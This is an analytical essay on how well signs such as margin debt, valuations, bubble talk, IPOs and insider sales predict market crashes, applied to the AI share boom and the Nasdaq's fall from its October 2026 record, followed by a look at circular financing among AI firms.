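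In an earlier study of share issues, *The Equity Share in New Issues and Aggregate Stock Returns* (2000), Malcolm Baker and Jeffrey Wurgler measured what proportion of the money American companies raised came from selling shares rather than borrowing. Between 1928 and 1997, market returns tended to be poor after years when this proportion was high. In 2006 they combined this measure with five others, including the number of companies going public and how much new shares rose on their first day, into an index of investor sentiment. When the index was high, shares in small, young, unprofitable and volatile companies went on to earn low returns.

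Other economists objected that share issues could be linked to poor returns even if managers had no foresight. If companies sell more shares whenever prices have risen, they will keep selling until prices fall and then stop. In hindsight, the heaviest selling will appear close to the peak, even though no manager knew where the peak was. Share issues may still be a useful sign, but a chart of past booms makes them look more reliable than they are.

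High prices relative to earnings are the most familiar warning sign, but they are a poor guide to timing. The Economist's *How to spot a bubble* describes high valuations as fairly good at predicting low long-run returns but useless over the short run. The standard measure, Shiller's CAPE, divides the market's price by its average earnings over ten years. It averaged about 15 until 1995 and more than 28 afterwards, so it made shares look overpriced almost constantly for three decades while their prices climbed.

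Dino Palazzo, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, thinks accounting rules caused much of the problem. Companies must deduct research spending from profits at once, although it may pay off for years, and as technology companies grew, this made the whole market's earnings look too low. He treated research as an investment and removed one-off write-downs. Swedroe reports in *The CAPE That Cried Wolf* that Palazzo's version forecast price changes over five years about 18% better than a simple historical average, whereas the usual CAPE did worse than the average. That is good for this kind of forecast, but it involves a long wait and leaves most of the variation in returns unexplained.

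### Who is buying

Robin Greenwood and Stefan Nagel came closest to testing the shoeshine boy idea in *Inexperienced Investors and Bubbles* (2009), which used the age of mutual fund managers as a stand-in for experience. Around the peak of the dot-com boom, funds run by younger managers held more technology shares than similar funds run by older ones. The younger managers, unlike their older peers, bought more after prices rose and sold after prices fell. Savers also moved a lot of money into the younger managers' funds shortly before the peak.

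Laboratory experiments fit this result. In a design from the 1980s, volunteers trade an asset that pays a small dividend in each of 15 rounds and is then worthless, so everyone can calculate its value. Beginners regularly push the price far above that value before it collapses. When the same group plays for a third time, usually no bubble forms.

This is decent evidence that inexperience helps inflate a bubble. It is much weaker evidence that the arrival of beginners predicts a crash, because Greenwood and Nagel studied a single boom that they already knew had ended badly. Young managers may also chase rising shares in booms that continue. The managers in the study were also professionals, so the findings may not apply to amateurs like the shoeshine boy.

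Professional investors may hold stocks they think are overpriced, so their presence in a market is weak evidence that its prices are reasonable. *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (2004), by Markus Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel, reports that hedge funds held a great deal of technology stock during the boom, then cut their holdings of particular companies before those companies' shares fell. The funds profited from much of the rise and avoided much of the fall. They seem to have thought that prices were too high but that other buyers would push them higher still.

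A sceptical fund that stayed out of the boom could be ruined before prices fell. Tiger Management, a large hedge fund that avoided technology shares, lost clients throughout the boom and announced in March 2000, the month the Nasdaq index peaked, that it was closing. So professional buying is no reassurance. Professional selling would be a better sign, but outsiders learn of it late because large American investment managers have up to 45 days after the end of a quarter to disclose their holdings.

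Stock analysts gave even less warning. Brad Barber and three other accounting and finance researchers found that by mid-2000 about 74% of analysts' outstanding recommendations were to buy and about 2% were to sell. Three years later, after most of the fall, 42% were to buy and 17% to sell, so the ratings mostly followed prices down. Many of the analysts worked for banks that wanted business from the companies they rated, so a high share of "buy" ratings was normal well before the peak.

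### When everyone is talking about a bubble

Talk of a bubble is the sign investors disagree about most, because some find it reassuring. Cathie Wood, who runs the investment firm ARK, has said that so much worry about AI hype reassures her.

Research by Christian Stolborg and Robin Greenwood (2025) gives her some support. They studied American shares since 1980 that had more than doubled in six months, were very expensive relative to sales or assets, and then lost at least half their value within two years. The financial press usually missed the peak, Klement writes in *If people talk about a bubble, it’s unlikely to crash soon*. Articles that described Yahoo as a bubble became more common about a year before its shares peaked. By the time the shares collapsed, the proportion of such articles had fallen to about half its level in 1997 and 1998. An exception was GameStop in 2021, which journalists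 called a bubble before it crashed. Klement also notes that about a quarter of these shares took more than a year after their peak to lose half their value.

The same research doesn't show that the danger is greatest when almost nobody is worried, as The Evidence-Based Investor concludes. The examples are shares that did crash, and most shares attract no talk of a bubble at most times, whether or not they are about to crash. If journalists are silent before 80% of crashes and also in 80% of cases where no crash follows, their silence doesn't help an investor predict a crash.

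Owen Lamont, a fund manager and former finance professor, takes the opposite view in *The myth that talking about bubbles prevents bubbles*. He shows that people argued openly about speculation in 1720, 1929 and 1999. The New York Times reported on a warning about "speculative mania" in April 1929, and journalists used the word "bubble" almost 6,000 times in 1999. He concludes that when everybody is asking about a bubble, there probably is one.

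Both sides could be right about their own evidence, since Lamont writes about whole markets and Stolborg and Greenwood about single companies. But all of Lamont's examples are famous bubbles, so he leaves out the times when people talked about a bubble and no crash followed. In early 2017 Paul McNamara, a fund manager, put together a portfolio of assets that journalists often called bubbles, including Tesla, Netflix, a bitcoin fund and a security that paid out as long as markets stayed calm. It gained 80% over the rest of the year, according to *The bubble index* (Rekenthaler, 2019). Some of the journalists were eventually right, since bitcoin lost about four fifths of its value in 2018 and the best-known security that depended on calm markets lost more than 90% in February that year. But Tesla and Netflix were worth many times more a few years later.

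### The Economist index

*Crying Wolf*, by Marco Grotteria, Afonso Alves Monteiro and Constantine Yannelis of London Business School and Cambridge, includes the false alarms. It uses language models to read nearly 796,000 articles that The Economist published between 1843 and 2013. The models picked out more than 400,000 about financial markets and scored each for signs of speculation. The economists compared the scores with 22 known bubbles in ten countries, from the British railway mania of the 1840s to the housing boom before 2008. According to Portfolio's *Közel a piaci összeomlás egy friss tanulmány szerint, évekig tarthat a hatása* (2026), five things identified bubbles particularly well: strong speculative stories, warnings from regulators, signs of excessive risk-taking, worries about overvaluation and reports of euphoria.

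Three statistical models turn the scores into a probability that a market is in a bubble. For September 2026, one gave 97% and the other two gave about 40%. The first model gave 89% for 1889 (shortly before the collapse of Barings bank), 92% for 2000 and 97% for 2007, according to Kurir's *Svetu preti finansijski krah*. All three readings for September 2026 are far above the historical average, but quoting only the 97% leaves out the two much lower ones.

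The journalists overestimated the risk. On average, their articles implied a 20% chance of a severe crash within six months, but one followed only 5.7% of the time. Estimates that are three and a half times too high can still be useful if they rise when a crash becomes more likely. *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Grotteria telling readers to ask whether journalists "are warning louder than usual", and Grotteria thinks they are.

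To test the index, the economists compared random months from bubbles with random ordinary months. Their preferred index was higher in the bubble month 74% of the time, and 94% of the time for the dot-com years. Chance alone would give 50%. An index that scores 74% might, for instance, flag 70% of bubble months and 35% of ordinary ones. If one month in ten belonged to a bubble, only about 18% of the flagged months would be bubble months, compared with 10% of months picked at random.

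The index may also look better than it would have at the time. The economists acknowledge that the language models scoring the old articles had been trained on text about past crashes. A model may rate an article from 1929 as more alarming because its training data covered the crash that October. The September 2026 reading also assumes that writers' alarm still means what it did in the historical sample, which ended 13 years earlier.

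Still, the index did help somewhat in forecasting returns. After it began to rise, the Nasdaq usually did much worse over the next one or two years, even after the economists adjusted for inflation, interest rates and valuations. It could not date a crash, because its warnings often came months or years before the peak. The index therefore cannot show that the bubble may be bursting right now, as the headline on Wilkins's article suggests. The 97% is one model's probability of a bubble, not the probability of a crash, as Kurir rightly warns.

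*Bubbles Talk* (Chen, Bredin and Potì, 2023) found that most of the features it took from news stories helped to predict statistical measures of a bubble, which is different from predicting the bubble's end. *Examining the Relationship between Scientific Publishing Activity and Hype-Driven Financial Bubbles* (2025) compared how scientists published and cited one another in the dot-com years and between 2017 and 2024, and found no reliable way to identify an AI bubble from these patterns.

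### Attempts to predict the timing

Talk and valuations may show that prices are high without showing when they will fall. For signs of timing, Yardeni Research, an investment research firm, looked at credit and interest rates. In October 2026 it published an experimental meter, built with Anthropic's Claude, that scores bubble conditions separately from possible triggers. Bubble conditions scored 83 out of 100 and triggers scored 34.

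According to Asianet Newsable's *Yardeni’s Meter Sees AI Bubble, But No Burst Yet*, the firm found 54 quarters since 1965 with that combination, and the S&P 500 entered a bear market within two years of only 9% of them. When both scores were high, a bear market followed within two years 42% of the time. Yardeni concluded that a bear market was unlikely in the next two years. AI shares have fallen steeply since their October highs, but the forecast concerns the whole S&P 500 and runs until the autumn of 2028.

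It is plausible that booms end when money becomes scarce, and this fits the sudden withdrawal of lenders in 1929. But 9% of 54 quarters is only about five. Each quarter is judged by the two years after it, so a single bear market can be counted for as many as eight consecutive quarters, and the same one may account for all five. The firm also chose its triggers knowing when past markets had fallen.

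A forecaster can avoid that problem by committing to a date in advance. Didier Sornette, a physicist at ETH Zurich, and his colleagues did so in *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2009). They wrote down when they expected certain bubbles to end and kept the documents secret, but published a checksum for each one, a code that changes if even one character of the document does. When they released the forecasts, readers could check that nobody had rewritten them or left out the failures.

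The group identified bubbles in Brazilian shares and in gold. Gold fell by more than a tenth between early December 2009 and February 2010, but by September 2011 it had reached about $1,900 an ounce, more than 50% above its December 2009 high. The group also issued a forecast for a bond index, but by its own later measure that bubble had already ended.

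## Signs of a market peak in the AI boom, and the fall since October 2026

Sornette's group wrote down its forecasts before the event. Few people did that for the AI boom, but most of the signs they point to have a date, so anyone can check what share prices did afterwards. The Nasdaq Composite, an index of shares listed on the Nasdaq exchange, is a convenient measure because technology companies make up much of its weight. It fell 12.4% from a record close of 27,599.79 on 6 October 2026 to 24,186.78 on 4 December, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 12/4/2026* (2026).

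### Small investors and borrowed money

American investors owed their brokers a record $1.502 trillion in June 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Stock market crash warning?*. This margin debt had risen 77% in 14 months. It had risen by at least 65% over a short period three times before in the past 30 years, and a steep fall in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, followed each time:

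| Rise in margin debt | Size of the rise | Later fall in the S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| March 1999 to March 2000 | 80% | 49% |
| June 2006 to July 2007 | 66% | 57% |
| March 2020 to October 2021 | 95% | about 25% |
| April 2025 to June 2026 | 77% | more than 10% by 20 November 2026 |

The three-out-of-three record is weaker than it looks, because each rise is measured up to the month when margin debt peaked, and nobody knew at the time which month that would be. In the pandemic boom, margin debt passed the 65% mark in early 2021, when the S&P 500 stood at about 3,800. The index rose roughly another 26% by January 2022, and at the bottom of the bear market that followed, it was only about 6% below 3,800.

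The research firm Fundstrat counts six times since 1960 when margin debt grew by more than 45% in a year, and share prices fell after five of them, according to UA.News' *US margin debt reaches record $1.5 trillion* (2026). In June 2026 the growth was 49%. Share prices always fall eventually, so the count means little without a time limit and a minimum size for the fall. Margin debt dropped to $1.417 trillion in July, as Dünya's *Wall Street'te tehlike çanları* reports, but share prices still rose to new records in August and October.

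Margin debt is also a poor measure of novice investing, because hedge funds borrow too. Customers of Robinhood, a trading app popular with small investors, owed $21.6 billion in the second quarter, 127% more than a year earlier. Their debt grew much faster than other investors' but was only 1.4% of all margin debt. UA.News describes one small borrower, a 29-year-old engineering consultant in Houston who owes more than $156,000 on his Tesla shares and once refinanced the house he shares with his mother to pay down the debt. He has been borrowing since 2021, so he isn't a newcomer to the market, though he otherwise sounds like a modern shoeshine boy.

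South Koreans had more than 100 million active share-trading accounts by late January 2026, about two for every inhabitant, though many people have several, so the figure overstates the number of investors. Investors' borrowing began to hurt them in June, when the Kospi, the country's main share index, had fallen more than 10% from its record as foreigners sold and local investors' leveraged bets unwound, according to Zhang (2026), in *How the AI trade is stirring dotcom-era jitters across global markets*.

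In Taiwan, people argued about whether the shoeshine rule was obsolete. In May 2026 a user of PTT, a popular bulletin board, wrote that for about a year he had heard older women and shopkeepers everywhere talking about shares. He had taken this as a sign that the market was overheating, but prices kept setting new records. udn's *AI狂潮下「擦鞋童理論」失靈？* reports that the favourite reply was that the shoeshine boy had made so much from AI shares that he was now the "shoeshine chairman", a pun on the Chinese words for "boy" and "chairman", which sound alike.

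Others on the board said the rule came from a time when ordinary people could hardly get financial information, whereas now anyone can buy an index fund on a phone. This is a good argument, and it applies beyond Taiwan. If shopkeepers talk about shares in every kind of market, their talk cannot help predict a crash. Some users added that AI was an industrial revolution with years to run, which is a claim about profits and needs its own evidence. Defenders of the rule answered that it was really a warning about euphoria and heavy borrowing, and that hearing people discuss shares was not enough reason to sell.

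The thread is also a rare record of the gains investors missed by following the rule. They complained that they had stayed in cash for years while the index climbed from above 10,000 points, and that people who ignored the rule were now far richer. But the thread appeared shortly before the June sell-off, and people who have made money are more willing to post than people who have lost it.

### Insiders selling shares

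SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, counts as an AI listing because it bought his AI start-up xAI earlier in 2026 and plans to expand its data centres. On 12 June it raised a record $75 billion by selling more than 555 million shares at $135 each, and the price closed that day at $160.95, according to KIOS's *SpaceX IPO makes history as largest ever* (2026). Investors valued the company at more than $2 trillion, although it had lost $4.3 billion in the first quarter and the research firm Morningstar put its worth at $780 billion.

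The shares climbed above $200 but fell back to around the issue price by 26 June, according to Hindustan Times' *Stock Market Close*. The New York Times reported that OpenAI might delay its own listing until 2027, partly because SpaceX's shares had done badly. Zhang quotes investors who thought companies were listing as fast as they did before the falls of 2000 and 2008. Bank of America said that seven of its ten warning signs had been triggered, about the average before bear markets since 1990. Some bear markets therefore began with fewer, and the average doesn't show how often seven signs were triggered without a bear market following.

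Anthropic listed on 19 November, six weeks after the market's peak. It priced its shares at $83, investors ordered about six times as many as it was selling, and the price closed the first day at $97.17, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). Including the extra shares its bankers had the right to buy, the company sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 (Anthropic, 2026), worth about $93.5 billion. A private sale to Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and other technology companies brought in a further $26 billion.

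Neither listing was much like Kennedy selling his portfolio. Anthropic issued about 956 million of the 980 million shares in its main offer, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). Existing holders sold the other 24 million, or about 2.4%, for roughly $2 billion. The money from new shares goes to the company, which can spend it on data centres, rather than to a founder who is selling. But the small share of old stock is only weak reassurance, because most existing holders could not sell yet. Their lock-ups end in stages around Anthropic's first earnings reports. Partly for that reason, the research firm PitchBook expects 2027 to be the weakest year in its forecast for the shares.

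Heads of AI companies have sold some of their own shares. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, sold six million between June and October 2025 for more than $1 billion, under a plan he had adopted that March. These were under 1% of his stake. The price then rose as high as $244, but by 4 December 2026 it had fallen to about $139, less than he had received per share. In October 2025 the Japanese investment company SoftBank sold its whole stake in Nvidia for $5.8 billion. It was not leaving AI, because it sold the stake to raise money to invest in OpenAI.

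### What the heads of AI companies said

Sam Altman told reporters at a dinner in August 2025 that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI and that somebody would lose a phenomenal amount of money. At the same dinner he said he expected OpenAI to spend trillions of dollars on data centres. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called the boom a kind of industrial bubble that October, but said it would leave useful inventions behind. In November Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the BBC that the boom had "elements of irrationality".

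Company heads gave these warnings ten to fourteen months before the Nasdaq's record, while prices were rising fast. But on the day of the record, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that demand for computing still exceeded supply, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026).

An executive risks little by warning of a bubble. Altman's example was start-ups with "three people and an idea" that raised money at enormous valuations, and an investor who gives up on those might put the money into OpenAI instead. His spending plans were better evidence of what he believed, and they suggested he did not think AI was in a bubble.

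### Imitators, and start-ups with nothing to sell

Late in a boom, companies with no connection to it try to join. In early 2023 BuzzFeed, a website best known for quizzes and lists, announced that it would use AI to create content, and its shares tripled overnight, according to a column on NDTV Profit (2026). Other companies copied the announcement, and their shares also jumped. The Singing Machine Company, which made karaoke machines, renamed itself Algorhythm Holdings in 2024. In February 2026 it published claims about its AI freight software, and shares in large American trucking companies fell sharply, although Algorhythm was worth only a few million dollars.

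Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau found a similar effect in the dot-com boom. The 95 companies they studied, which adopted internet names in 1998 and 1999, beat the market by about 74% in the ten days around the announcement, whether or not they did much business online. Most of those name changes came within two years of the crash, but BuzzFeed's move came more than three and a half years before the Nasdaq's October 2026 record. An early imitator therefore shows that investors have become careless about one small stock, but companies may go on imitating for years before the market peaks.

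Investors made their largest bets on companies without products in private markets. In April 2025, Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence raised $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion. It had no product and did not plan to sell one until it had built a superintelligent system. That July, Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion before it had released a product.

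Such prices are less absurd than they look if a few AI companies become enormous. Ignoring the years of waiting, a 3.2% chance of ending up worth $1 trillion justifies paying $32 billion today. Anthropic, which did not exist before 2021, passed $1 trillion on its first day of trading. But the same reasoning can justify almost any price for almost any start-up, since nobody can measure whether the chance is 3% or 0.03%. If it is 0.03%, $32 billion is about a hundred times too much.

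### Prices compared with profits

In June the S&P 500 traded at about 21.2 times the profits analysts expected for the coming year, against a ten-year average of 18.9, according to Financial Mail. Shiller's CAPE, which divides prices by average inflation-adjusted profits over the past ten years, was about 41, against a long-run average of 27.2 in JPMorgan's market guide. Shares looked only a little expensive relative to expected profits but extremely expensive by CAPE, because profits had grown so quickly that their ten-year average was far below their current level.

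Chen Zhao, chief strategist at the research firm Alpine Macro, took the rapid growth in profits as proof that the boom was not yet a bubble. In the late 1990s, he argued, investors paid more and more for each dollar of profit, and sometimes preferred companies that had none. In 2026 share prices were rising because profits were, and investors still sold the shares of any company that disappointed them. Shares of Broadcom, which designs AI chips, had just fallen 15% because its forecast was good but not exceptional. Zhao expected a bubble later in the decade, but he was suspicious of how many people were sure that one had already arrived.

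The ratio then fell a long way. *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026), Reuters' market report for 4 December as printed in The Business Times, says the S&P 500 traded at "about seven times expected earnings". That must be a misprint for 17, since seven would mean that expected profits had roughly tripled in six months. At 17, almost all of the fall in the ratio since June came from higher profit forecasts. The index fell only slightly, from around 7,400 to 7,297, while the expected profit behind it (the index divided by the ratio) rose from about 350 points to about 430.

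So shares became cheaper mainly on the assumption that analysts' profit forecasts are right. Much of the expected growth comes from AI-related companies, and chip makers' profits depend largely on how much data-centre builders decide to spend. If profits turned out 20% lower than expected, 7,297 would again be about 21 times earnings. Zhao's argument has the same weakness, because a boom driven by profits can still depend on spending that will not last.

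The newly listed companies have little profit to compare with their share prices. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at its first closing price, counting all the shares it may have to issue. Six months before the listing, private investors had valued it at $965 billion. Its annualised revenue at the end of October was $81 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* (2026), so investors were paying about 22 times sales. Goldman Sachs analysts do not expect the company to have a full year of positive free cash flow until 2030.

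### From the record to 4 December

The Nasdaq closed at a record on 6 October in a rally driven by a few very large companies. By late that morning, 48 Nasdaq shares had reached their highest price in a year and 123 had reached their lowest, according to Khaleej Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq hit record highs as Treasury yields stall, oil slips* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Nasdaq Composite at the close | Below the record |
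|---|---|---|
| 6 October | 27,600 | – |
| 2 November | about 25,170 | 8.8% |
| 19 November | about 23,880 | 13.5% |
| 20 November | 22,618 | 18% |
| 27 November | about 24,130 | 12.6% |
| 4 December | 24,187 | 12.4% |

The Nasdaq 100, which covers roughly the hundred largest non-financial companies on the exchange, fell faster. On 2 November it closed 10.4% below its record, its third correction of the year, according to MarketWatch's *Nasdaq-100 tumbles into its third correction this year as AI worries mount* (2026). The index fell 12% and 11% in the first two, and set new records after each. Steve Sosnick, a strategist at the brokerage Interactive Brokers, said investors had begun to doubt whether the borrowing for data centres would pay off. He added that many were already fully invested in technology and so had less spare cash to buy with when prices dropped, which is a credible modern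 version of the worry that the market is running out of buyers.

On 20 November the Nasdaq Composite lost 5.3% in a day, which wiped out its gain for the year, and the S&P 500 entered a correction. Investors feared a slowdown in data-centre construction and tighter American rules on chip exports, according to CBS News' *Stocks enter correction territory, driven by a deepening tech rout* (2026). Anthropic's shares fell 9.3% on their second day of trading, to $88.14. Chris Larkin of the brokerage E*TRADE pointed out that only five of the 15 corrections from all-time highs since 1983 had become bear markets. That record makes one in three a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that this correction will become one.

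The Business Times' *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide* (2026) reports that on 25 November the Nasdaq 100 fell during the day to about 24,900, more than 20% below its 6 October peak, before recovering to close near 26,047. That fall counts as a bear market by intraday prices, but investors usually use closing prices, and by that measure the index was down about 17%. *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (Troise, 2026) reports that the week was Wall Street's best in more than a year.

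On 4 December AI shares sank again after reports that Nvidia would probably file its quarterly accounts late and that OpenAI was missing its sales targets. Nvidia fell 7.8%, Oracle fell 9.5%, and the neoclouds CoreWeave, Nebius and Iren each fell more than 11%. Anthropic rose 4.1%. After that day, an index of chip makers' shares was still up 32% for the year.

### Other reasons for the fall

Several ordinary causes could explain the fall, so it may not be the start of an AI bust. Inflation was 3.8%, nearly twice the Federal Reserve's target, and investors expected the central bank to raise interest rates in December. The White House had also announced new tariffs on 14 economies.

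Higher interest rates could explain why technology shares suffered most. If the return that investors demand rises from 8% to 9%, the value today of a $100 profit due in 20 years falls by 17%, from $21.45 to $17.84, while that of a $100 profit due next year falls by less than 1%. Companies whose large profits lie far in the future therefore lose the most value.

But long-term rates did not rise over the whole period. The yield on ten-year American government bonds fell as low as 5.28% on 6 October, the day of the record, and was down to 5.008% by 4 December, according to RTTNews' *Renewed AI Concerns Contribute To Significant Weakness On Wall Street* (2026). On the day of the record, traders already largely expected the December rate rise. Surprise inflation pushed prices down on the morning of 25 November, but they recovered by the evening.

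Comparing indexes also shows that this was mostly a fall in AI shares. Tariffs, inflation and interest rates affect most companies, and smaller ones often have the most trouble borrowing. Yet between the record and 4 December, the Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies, fell only 2.0%, and the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell 1.5%. The S&P 500 fell 6.7% and the Nasdaq Composite 12.4%. On 4 December, more S&P 500 shares rose than fell, although the index lost 1.5%. La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 10/6/2026* (2026) gives the earlier index levels.

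Part of the S&P 500's fall came from Nvidia, which was worth nearly $6 trillion at its peak. By the afternoon of 4 December its share price was $139.08 (Ivanov, 2026, *Nasdaq 100 falls 2.2% as Nvidia drops 7.6% on AI profit doubts*), 43% below its high of $244, a loss of about $2.5 trillion in market value. If all the companies in the index were worth about $68 trillion at the record, a rough estimate, Nvidia alone accounts for more than half of the index's fall.

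Nvidia also had a leadership crisis. Huang resigned in November and later returned as chief executive, and the shares lost more than 25% between the start of the affair and 20 November. Some of that loss is unrelated to whether AI is profitable. But the timing limits how much the affair can explain, because most of the first drop, which put the Nasdaq 100 into a correction on 2 November, took place in October. Other AI companies have done as badly or worse without a leadership crisis. Oracle's shares reached their lowest price in more than three years on 4 December. The NDTV Profit columnist calculated in late November that the average AI share was down 53%, leaving out cash-rich companies such as Meta and Google.

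Doubt about whether AI spending will pay off is thus the best single explanation for the fall, though Nvidia's troubles made the fall deeper. Prices have moved as if investors changed their minds about future profits, but no company has yet reported the profits that would show whether the doubt is justified.

### What selling on each sign would have done

The table shows how the Nasdaq Composite moved from the close on the dates of four signs. Positive figures are gains that someone who sold at that close missed, and negative figures are losses they avoided. The figures exclude dividends, tax and interest on cash.

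| Sign | Index on the day | To the record, 6 October | To the low, 20 November | To 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's remark, 15 August 2025 | 21,623 | +27.6% | +4.6% | +11.9% |
| SpaceX's listing, 12 June 2026 | 25,889 | +6.6% | –12.6% | –6.6% |
| Record margin debt, 26 June 2026 | 25,298 | +9.1% | –10.6% | –4.4% |
| Anthropic's listing, 19 November 2026 | 23,879 | – | –5.3% | +1.3% |

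The June levels come from Business Standard's *US stocks rise after oil eases and SpaceX soars in its debut* and the Associated Press's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 6/26/2026* (2026).

Of the first four signs, Altman's remark was the costliest to act on. Even at its November low, the index was higher than on the day the press reported the remark. Someone who sold that day and earned 4% a year on the cash would have been about 6% behind the index by December. Acting on a fifth sign would have cost far more. In February 2023 the investment adviser Joshua Brown published an article called "The AI Bubble of 2023", when an Nvidia share cost about $22 after adjusting for later splits. Someone who sold $10,000 of the shares that day missed a gain of about $101,000 at the peak, and of about $53,000 by 4 December 2026, after the shares had fallen 43%.

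SpaceX's listing worked best as a signal to sell. Someone who sold then avoided a 6.6% loss, though prices first rose by the same percentage. The table overstates how useful margin debt was, because the regulator publishes each month's figure some weeks later. Technology shares fell until 29 July, so anyone who waited for the figure probably sold at a lower price than the table assumes, and may have gained nothing.

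There is good reason to distrust any table like this, because the results depend heavily on the end date. The Anthropic row changes from a loss avoided to a gain missed within two weeks. All four signs will seem to have been good warnings if the Nasdaq halves in 2027, but false alarms if it reaches a new record in the spring. The two June signs also amount to little more than one, since the same rise in share prices encouraged investors to borrow and SpaceX to list.

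None of the four has yet been followed by a crash, which Greenwood and colleagues defined for industries as a fall of 40% from a peak. To meet that definition, the Nasdaq Composite would have to close below about 16,560, another 32% down from its level on 4 December.

### Signs to define and date in advance

The NDTV Profit columnist wrote in June that the AI bubble would pop if SpaceX's listing "bombed". The shares did well on the first day but, by his account, fell close to 50% over the next month, so his forecast could be judged right or wrong. Gary Gensler, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2021 to 2025, has made a forecast that is easier to check. He expects the AI bubble to burst and cause a recession before the 2028 American presidential election, according to Euro.cz (2026).

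Euro.cz also quotes Jan Vašík, a Czech fund manager who will start using the word bubble if three of five signs appear. The signs are big data-centre operators cutting their plans, a growing share of construction paid for with debt, longer depreciation periods for hardware, a halt in the growth of company budgets for AI, and more listings by loss-making companies. In November he judged that the debt sign had appeared, because the five largest operators had borrowed more than $370 billion in the bond market by 4 November. He did not count the first sign, since those companies were still promising to spend more in 2027. SpaceX and Anthropic arguably meet the last. Vašík set no thresholds, so two people could apply his list on the same day and reach different totals.

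A writer who wants to learn something from the next few years could fix the thresholds now, note the day each sign appears, and record whether the Nasdaq Composite closes 40% below a peak within two years of that day. The numbers here are choices, and others would do as well:

1. Loss-making companies raise more than $50 billion by listing in the United States in a single quarter. This already happened on 12 June 2026, so its two years end on 12 June 2028.
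2. Margin debt falls 20% below its June 2026 record, to about $1.2 trillion. The date is the day the regulator publishes the figure. July's fall was less than 6%.
3. One of the four biggest builders lowers its published forecast for capital spending and blames weak demand. Microsoft's cut in October doesn't count, because the company blamed late deliveries.
4. Anthropic's directors and executives together sell more than 10% of their shares within six months of the first release of locked-up stock, other than under plans they adopted before the listing. American rules require them to report such trades within two business days.
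5. The share of taxi drivers who have bought AI-related shares with borrowed money in the past three months doubles within a year. The writer has to put the same question to 100 drivers at the same ranks every quarter. If 20 say yes the first time, a later count of 26 could easily be chance, because the margin of error on the difference between two such surveys is about 11 points. A count of 40 could not.

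## How a fall in AI investment would spread and what it would leave behind

AI shares have already fallen far enough to hurt their owners. Whether construction also stops depends largely on lenders, because three of the four biggest builders now spend more cash than they take in, and many smaller companies in the industry depend on loans or on money from one another.

### From Nvidia back to Nvidia

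The deals between Nvidia, OpenAI and CoreWeave are an example of circular financing. Nvidia is investing $30 billion in OpenAI, according to Liu and Mishra's *Who's paying whom?*. OpenAI rents computers from the neocloud CoreWeave, under contracts that the two companies valued in 2025 at up to $22.4 billion. CoreWeave borrows money to buy those computers' chips from Nvidia, which has also bought $2 billion of CoreWeave's shares.

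The loop can raise Nvidia's sales by more than Nvidia invests. Suppose, with invented figures, that CoreWeave buys $10 billion of chips with $2 billion of its own money and a five-year loan of $8 billion at 10%. OpenAI agrees to rent the chips for five years at $3 billion a year, and pays the first year's rent with money from Nvidia. Nvidia has invested $3 billion and sold $10 billion of chips, because lenders will lend against rent that OpenAI has only promised. OpenAI has to pay the other four years' rent with money from its customers or from more investors.

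Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November that big cloud companies and chip makers had invested over $100 billion in AI labs and cloud start-ups (Richter, 2026, *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability*). The sum is small for the investors but critical for the recipients, which will eventually have to replace it with revenue from customers.

A guarantee is riskier for a supplier than buying shares in a customer, where it can lose only what it paid. When Mint's *Nvidia’s $750 billion circular financing loop* appeared in July, Nvidia's filings showed about $3.5 billion of guarantees, and the company was discussing $250 billion of backing for a single OpenAI project. Viram Shah, the head of the investment firm Vested Finance, compared the arrangement to a father co-signing his son's home loan, so that the bank looks at the father's finances as well as the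 son's. Liu and Mishra put Nvidia's guarantee for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio at up to $105 billion.

### One missed payment

In the invented example, CoreWeave receives $3 billion a year in rent, spends $640 million running the chips and $2.11 billion on the loan, and keeps $250 million. Suppose that in the second year OpenAI can't raise money and misses a quarterly payment of $750 million, which equals three years of CoreWeave's margin.

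If other customers want the chips, CoreWeave can rent them out again and the trouble spreads no further. If the market has spare capacity, CoreWeave may default, and the lenders then take and sell the chips. After a year of repayments, CoreWeave still owes about $6.7 billion. If the chips sell for half of what they cost, the lenders recover $5 billion and lose $1.7 billion.

A guarantee shifts part of that loss to the chip supplier. If Nvidia had promised that the chips would be worth at least $6 billion, it would pay the lenders $1 billion, and they would lose only $700 million. But Nvidia's stakes in OpenAI and CoreWeave would also lose value, and CoreWeave would stop ordering chips, so Nvidia would have to pay just when its sales were falling. It could easily afford $1 billion. Even the full $105 billion for the Ohio project is less than its latest quarter's revenue, though revenue is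 not profit, and a general slump could bring many claims at once.

Borrowers who have paid on time can also be hurt. After losing money on one loan secured by chips, lenders demand higher interest on the next or refuse to lend. A neocloud that needs to replace an expiring loan can then fail even though its customers are still paying to rent its chips.

CoreWeave has some of these weak points. According to *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026), Microsoft supplied about two thirds of its revenue in 2025, and one of its loans runs about 24 months longer than the average customer contract behind it. The lenders in an earlier $7.5 billion deal included CDPQ, which manages pensions in Quebec, and funds run by Blackstone, Magnetar and Carlyle. CoreWeave does have an unusual safeguard, since Nvidia has promised that until 2032 it will buy any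 capacity CoreWeave can't sell.

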